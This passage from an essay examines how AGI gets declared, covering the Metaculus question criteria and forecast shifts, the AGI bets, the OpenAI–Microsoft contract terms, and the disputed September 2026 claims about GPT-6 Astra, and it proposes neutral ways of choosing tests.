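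The minimum for each ability also excludes many people. Very few people are above the human median on all ten abilities, so the median would be too high. If the minimum is the level that nine people in ten reach, and the abilities are unrelated, 35% of people pass all ten. The abilities are related, so the true share would be higher, but many people would still fail at least one. Setting the minimum below the median seems sensible, because its purpose is to catch missing abilities, not weak ones.

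Examiners can reasonably ask machines to pass a test that many people would fail, because they can assume much less about a machine, whose abilities may not occur together as a person's usually do. Refusing a certificate also doesn't show that a system is below human level. A deaf mathematician would miss the minimum for hearing, but that wouldn't mean she lacked general intelligence.

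## Who decides, and by what rules

People can argue for years about whether AI has reached human level without settling it. But forecasters, gamblers and the parties to a contract need an answer, because somebody has to award points or pay money. They have to write down in advance what will count as human level, often before anyone knows which tasks will be hard for AI systems.

### Two questions on Metaculus

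The rules that forecasters quote most often come from Metaculus, an online platform where people predict events and earn points for accuracy. About 1,800 people have forecast when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and about 1,900 have forecast when someone will announce the first "general" one. Each question has four criteria, and a single system, rather than a bundle of specialised programs, has to meet them all.

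Metaculus' weak and general AGI questions use different human standards. An early version of the weak question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has four tasks that are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person. The general question's rules, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, require only that at least some humans can do each task.

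| Question | Criterion | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Models have passed five- and fifteen-minute tests with untrained judges |
| Weak | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Probably met |
| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Almost certainly met |
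| Weak | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Reportedly unmet in February |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine | No reported trial of this length |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot | No reported demonstration |
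| General | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and others | Met |
| General | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Probably met |

Some of these criteria were outdated or hard to verify. A language model had passed 90% on the original Winograd sentences two months before the weak question opened. The early version also required that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A company that trains on much of the web could hardly confirm that, and Metaculus later dropped the limit.

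*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest part of the weak question because it is the only part with an opponent. It is also the hardest part to judge. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "ambiguous" about a month after it opened. Whoever settles the weak question will therefore have to decide which other Turing tests are similar enough to the Loebner one.

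By February 2026, Ethan Mollick thought that only the Atari game was left, according to Blockchain News. GPT-6 Astra may well be able to learn it, since it learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people who completed them. But someone has to connect a model to *Montezuma's Revenge*, let it play from the images alone and publish the result, and no AI company has much to gain from that. Even a perfect run would be hard to interpret, because players have published maps and walkthroughs of the game for decades and the model has probably read them.

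For the weak question, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria is enough, and a demonstration isn't strictly required. If people dispute it, the question's author chooses two AI experts, and the three decide by majority vote.

For the general question, a system needs to succeed only once at the Turing test and once at the model car, provided that Metaculus's administrators consider the Turing test well designed. Neither demonstration would test whether the system can succeed reliably.

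### Why the forecast moved later

In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for weakly general AI was April 2027. By June 2026, the median had moved 14 months later, to June 2028, although models had improved a great deal in between.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | Months ahead | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 | June 2033 |
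| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 | 8 November 2030 |

Most of the delay came from the passing of time. Between October 2025 and June 2026, about eight months went by and the Metaculus median moved about eight months later, so the event stayed 24 months away. A forecast behaves like this when people think that an event has the same chance of happening every month, however long they have already waited. If that chance is r, the median wait m satisfies

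(1 − r)^m = 0.5

With m = 24, r is about 2.8% a month. A constant chance makes more sense for a test that somebody might eventually run than for an ability that is steadily improving.

The wording of the question is therefore a plausible cause. If models already met most of the criteria, further improvement would do little to bring the date closer, and the date would depend on when someone showed that a model met the rest. But there is no direct evidence that forecasters reasoned this way. In October 2025, the factors users had listed on the question's page included a war over Taiwan and delays in connecting data centres to the power grid, but none concerned the wording. The question's author, listed only as Anthony, opened it in January 2020 as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

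The wording can't explain the whole pattern either. From August to October 2025, the median moved six months later, more than the passing of two months can explain. Between June and October 2026, it moved more than nine months earlier, with no known change to the criteria. GPT-6 Astra came out that September, and its quality probably made people expect every kind of AGI sooner. Some forecasters may also ignore the criteria and predict when AI will match their own idea of AGI.

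By late October 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. That can be sensible because the question resolves to the day when someone first publicly described a qualifying system, even if the judges recognise it only later. Some forecasters may think such a system already exists, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

### How the criterion changes the date

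In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2027, a machine that could pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test in May 2029, and the first general system in June 2033. All three forecasts come from the same month and platform, so the gap of almost six years between the first and last is mostly due to differences in what each question requires.

If a system has to meet every criterion, it qualifies only when it meets the last one. Let T₁ to T₄ be the dates on which it meets each of four criteria. The date for the whole question is

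T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

Adding a criterion can therefore delay the date but never bring it forward. Someone who expects models to pass the other three parts of the general question in 2028, but no robot to assemble the Ferrari until 2033, should forecast 2033. The robot task alone determines that date, so a reader who took it as a forecast for intellectual work would be off by five years.

The bet between Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil has only one criterion, a Turing test. Kapor bet in 2002 that no machine would pass it by 2029. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing the machine and two hours with each of three people. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market on the date of AGI, suggests the bet's rules as a possible standard. When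 that market opened, forecasters on Metaculus gave about an 88% chance that a machine would pass the bet's test before 2030.

Kurzweil could lose the bet even if a capable enough model exists, because someone has to organise a day of interviews and supply a model that will pose as human. AI companies generally train their models to say that they are AI. His loss would be evidence about what machines can do only if someone had actually run the test.

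Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten tasks for a bet, which Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Allowing two failures greatly improves Brundage's chance of winning. If AI had an independent 80% chance of doing each task by the deadline, its chance of doing at least eight would be about 68%, compared with 11% for all ten.

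Three of the ten tasks, however, are a Pulitzer-standard book, an Oscar-standard screenplay and a Nobel-standard scientific discovery, each with little or no human help. If a system failed all three, Marcus would win the bet, even if the system outperformed nearly everyone at the other seven. Hardly any person has done even one of the three, so his win would mean that AI had missed a standard far above that of a typical adult.

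Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an even stricter standard. It defined AGI as a system that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question resolves when most panel members agree that such a system exists. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the median panellist put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments.

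The 2050 figure assumes that AGI will arrive this century, which the experts consider 80% likely. Their estimates therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance doesn't reach 50% until later. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different people's answers.

In June 2026, the Metaculus forecast for its general system was 2033, 17 years before the institute's forecast of 2050, even though only Metaculus requires a robot. The institute's definition is so demanding that a system that beat the top tenth of professionals in every office job except translation would not meet it. The definition probably explains only part of the gap, because the institute's panel consists of different people, who may be more cautious about AI in general.

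Resolving a question by expert agreement avoids one of Metaculus's problems, because a panel doesn't have to wait for a result on an Atari game. But the answer then depends on what the experts think "AGI" means when they vote. Marcus and Eddy Keming Chen, both academics, looked at much the same evidence in early 2026 and came to opposite conclusions. If experts still disagree like that in 2050, the vote could fail even if the system is good enough.

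### When a contract depends on the answer

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's technology, and some of those rights were to end once OpenAI reached AGI. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could earn its early investors about $100 billion in profit.

Profit is far easier to measure than intelligence. But a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product that many people want, and a human-level system might earn much less if several rivals sold something similar. The $100 billion threshold was useful for deciding when investors had received enough, which was perhaps its real purpose.

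OpenAI also stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one. In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration OpenAI made. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 with or without AGI, which made the panel's verdict less important.

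The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or which definition it would use. An independent panel can prevent either company from deciding in its own favour, but its members would still have to define "AGI" before looking at any evidence. Aguilera Briones argues that nobody can rule on a contractual right that depends on AGI until someone has settled what counts as AGI, and that at present this is settled informally.

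### The claims of September 2026

Nobody convened a panel to judge GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI launched it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, closed the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), the education writer Stefan Bauschard reads this as a historical claim, like dating the smartphone era from a phone that lacked most of what phones do today. He thinks Astra may begin such an era without being AGI itself. Brockman went further in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said, "AGI has arrived."

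*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, published the review on 10 September. The review compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, including Turing's game, Nilsson's employment test and the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet, which Marcus had cited in his reply to Huang.

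The review concludes that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed. Its table has only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Those models may well be weaker than Astra, but their results don't show what Astra can do under the same conditions.

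Evidence from stronger models causes the same problem. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it. The society counts this as evidence of what OpenAI is developing, but not of what Astra can do alone.

The society ran no tests of its own, so the review is only as good as the results it had, and most of those came from OpenAI. It is still useful because it includes scores that OpenAI didn't put first. OpenAI opened its announcement with three of Astra's best results:

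- 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath
- 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3
- 100% on ExploitBench

The society lists others that OpenAI also reported:

- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0
- 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam
- 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0
- 41.4% on AutomationBench

Someone who saw only the first list would think Astra had almost nothing left to learn, and someone who saw only the second would think it fails a large share of what people ask it to do. Neither list includes a human score, so neither shows whether Astra matches people. The first list also omits the 62.7% that ARC Prize reported for Astra with its Standard harness.

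### Who should choose the test

Developers can make an ordinary record look excellent by choosing which results to report after seeing them. Suppose a model has an independent 15% chance of a near-perfect score on any given benchmark, and its developer runs twenty. The chance of at least three near-perfect scores is about 60%, and the developer could report only those. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many benchmarks the developer ran.

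Aguilera Briones scores each definition on five criteria for how well it can settle a public dispute. He also suggests auditing who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the result, who can verify it from outside and who may revise the rule. Here is how that audit might look for three of the cases above.

| Audit question | Metaculus's weak question | OpenAI–Microsoft terms of October 2025 | Brockman's claim |
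|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule? | One Metaculus user | The two companies | Nobody stated one |
| Who gains from the verdict? | Forecasters, in points | OpenAI if early, Microsoft if late | OpenAI |
| Who certifies? | In a dispute, the author and two experts he picks | An expert panel | Brockman |
| Who can check from outside? | Anyone, if the demonstration is public | The panel | Those who test the released model |
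| Who may revise the rule? | Metaculus | The two companies | There is no rule to revise |

Metaculus does best on this audit, although its criteria are poor measures of general intelligence, because a neutral judge can apply a bad test fairly. A company with billions at stake can also propose a good test, and Aguilera Briones accepts that a criterion doesn't become false just because its author profits from it. But he compares such a criterion to a safety standard written by the company it regulates, which the public has reason to distrust even if its technical content is sound.

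The best argument for involving developers is that they know their systems. They know what was in the training data, so they can look for leaked test questions, and they know which settings a model needs. OpenAI, for example, noticed how much ARC Prize's harness was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol's performance.

But a developer looks harder for mistakes that lower its score than for mistakes that raise it. OpenAI had a strong reason to investigate Sol's low score, and would have had much less reason to investigate a suspiciously high one. Developers should therefore supply access, settings and information about training data, while outsiders choose the tasks and the human standard beforehand, run the test and publish every result. ARC Prize came close to this when it ran Astra under both harnesses and reported both scores.

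Outsiders also have a stake in the result. ARC Prize attracts attention as long as AI can't solve its puzzles, and Marcus has a public bet against rapid progress. One solution comes from commercial arbitration, where each side often names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. OpenAI and Microsoft could have chosen their panel that way. It would also improve on Metaculus's rule, under which the question's author casts one of the three votes and chooses the people who cast the other two.
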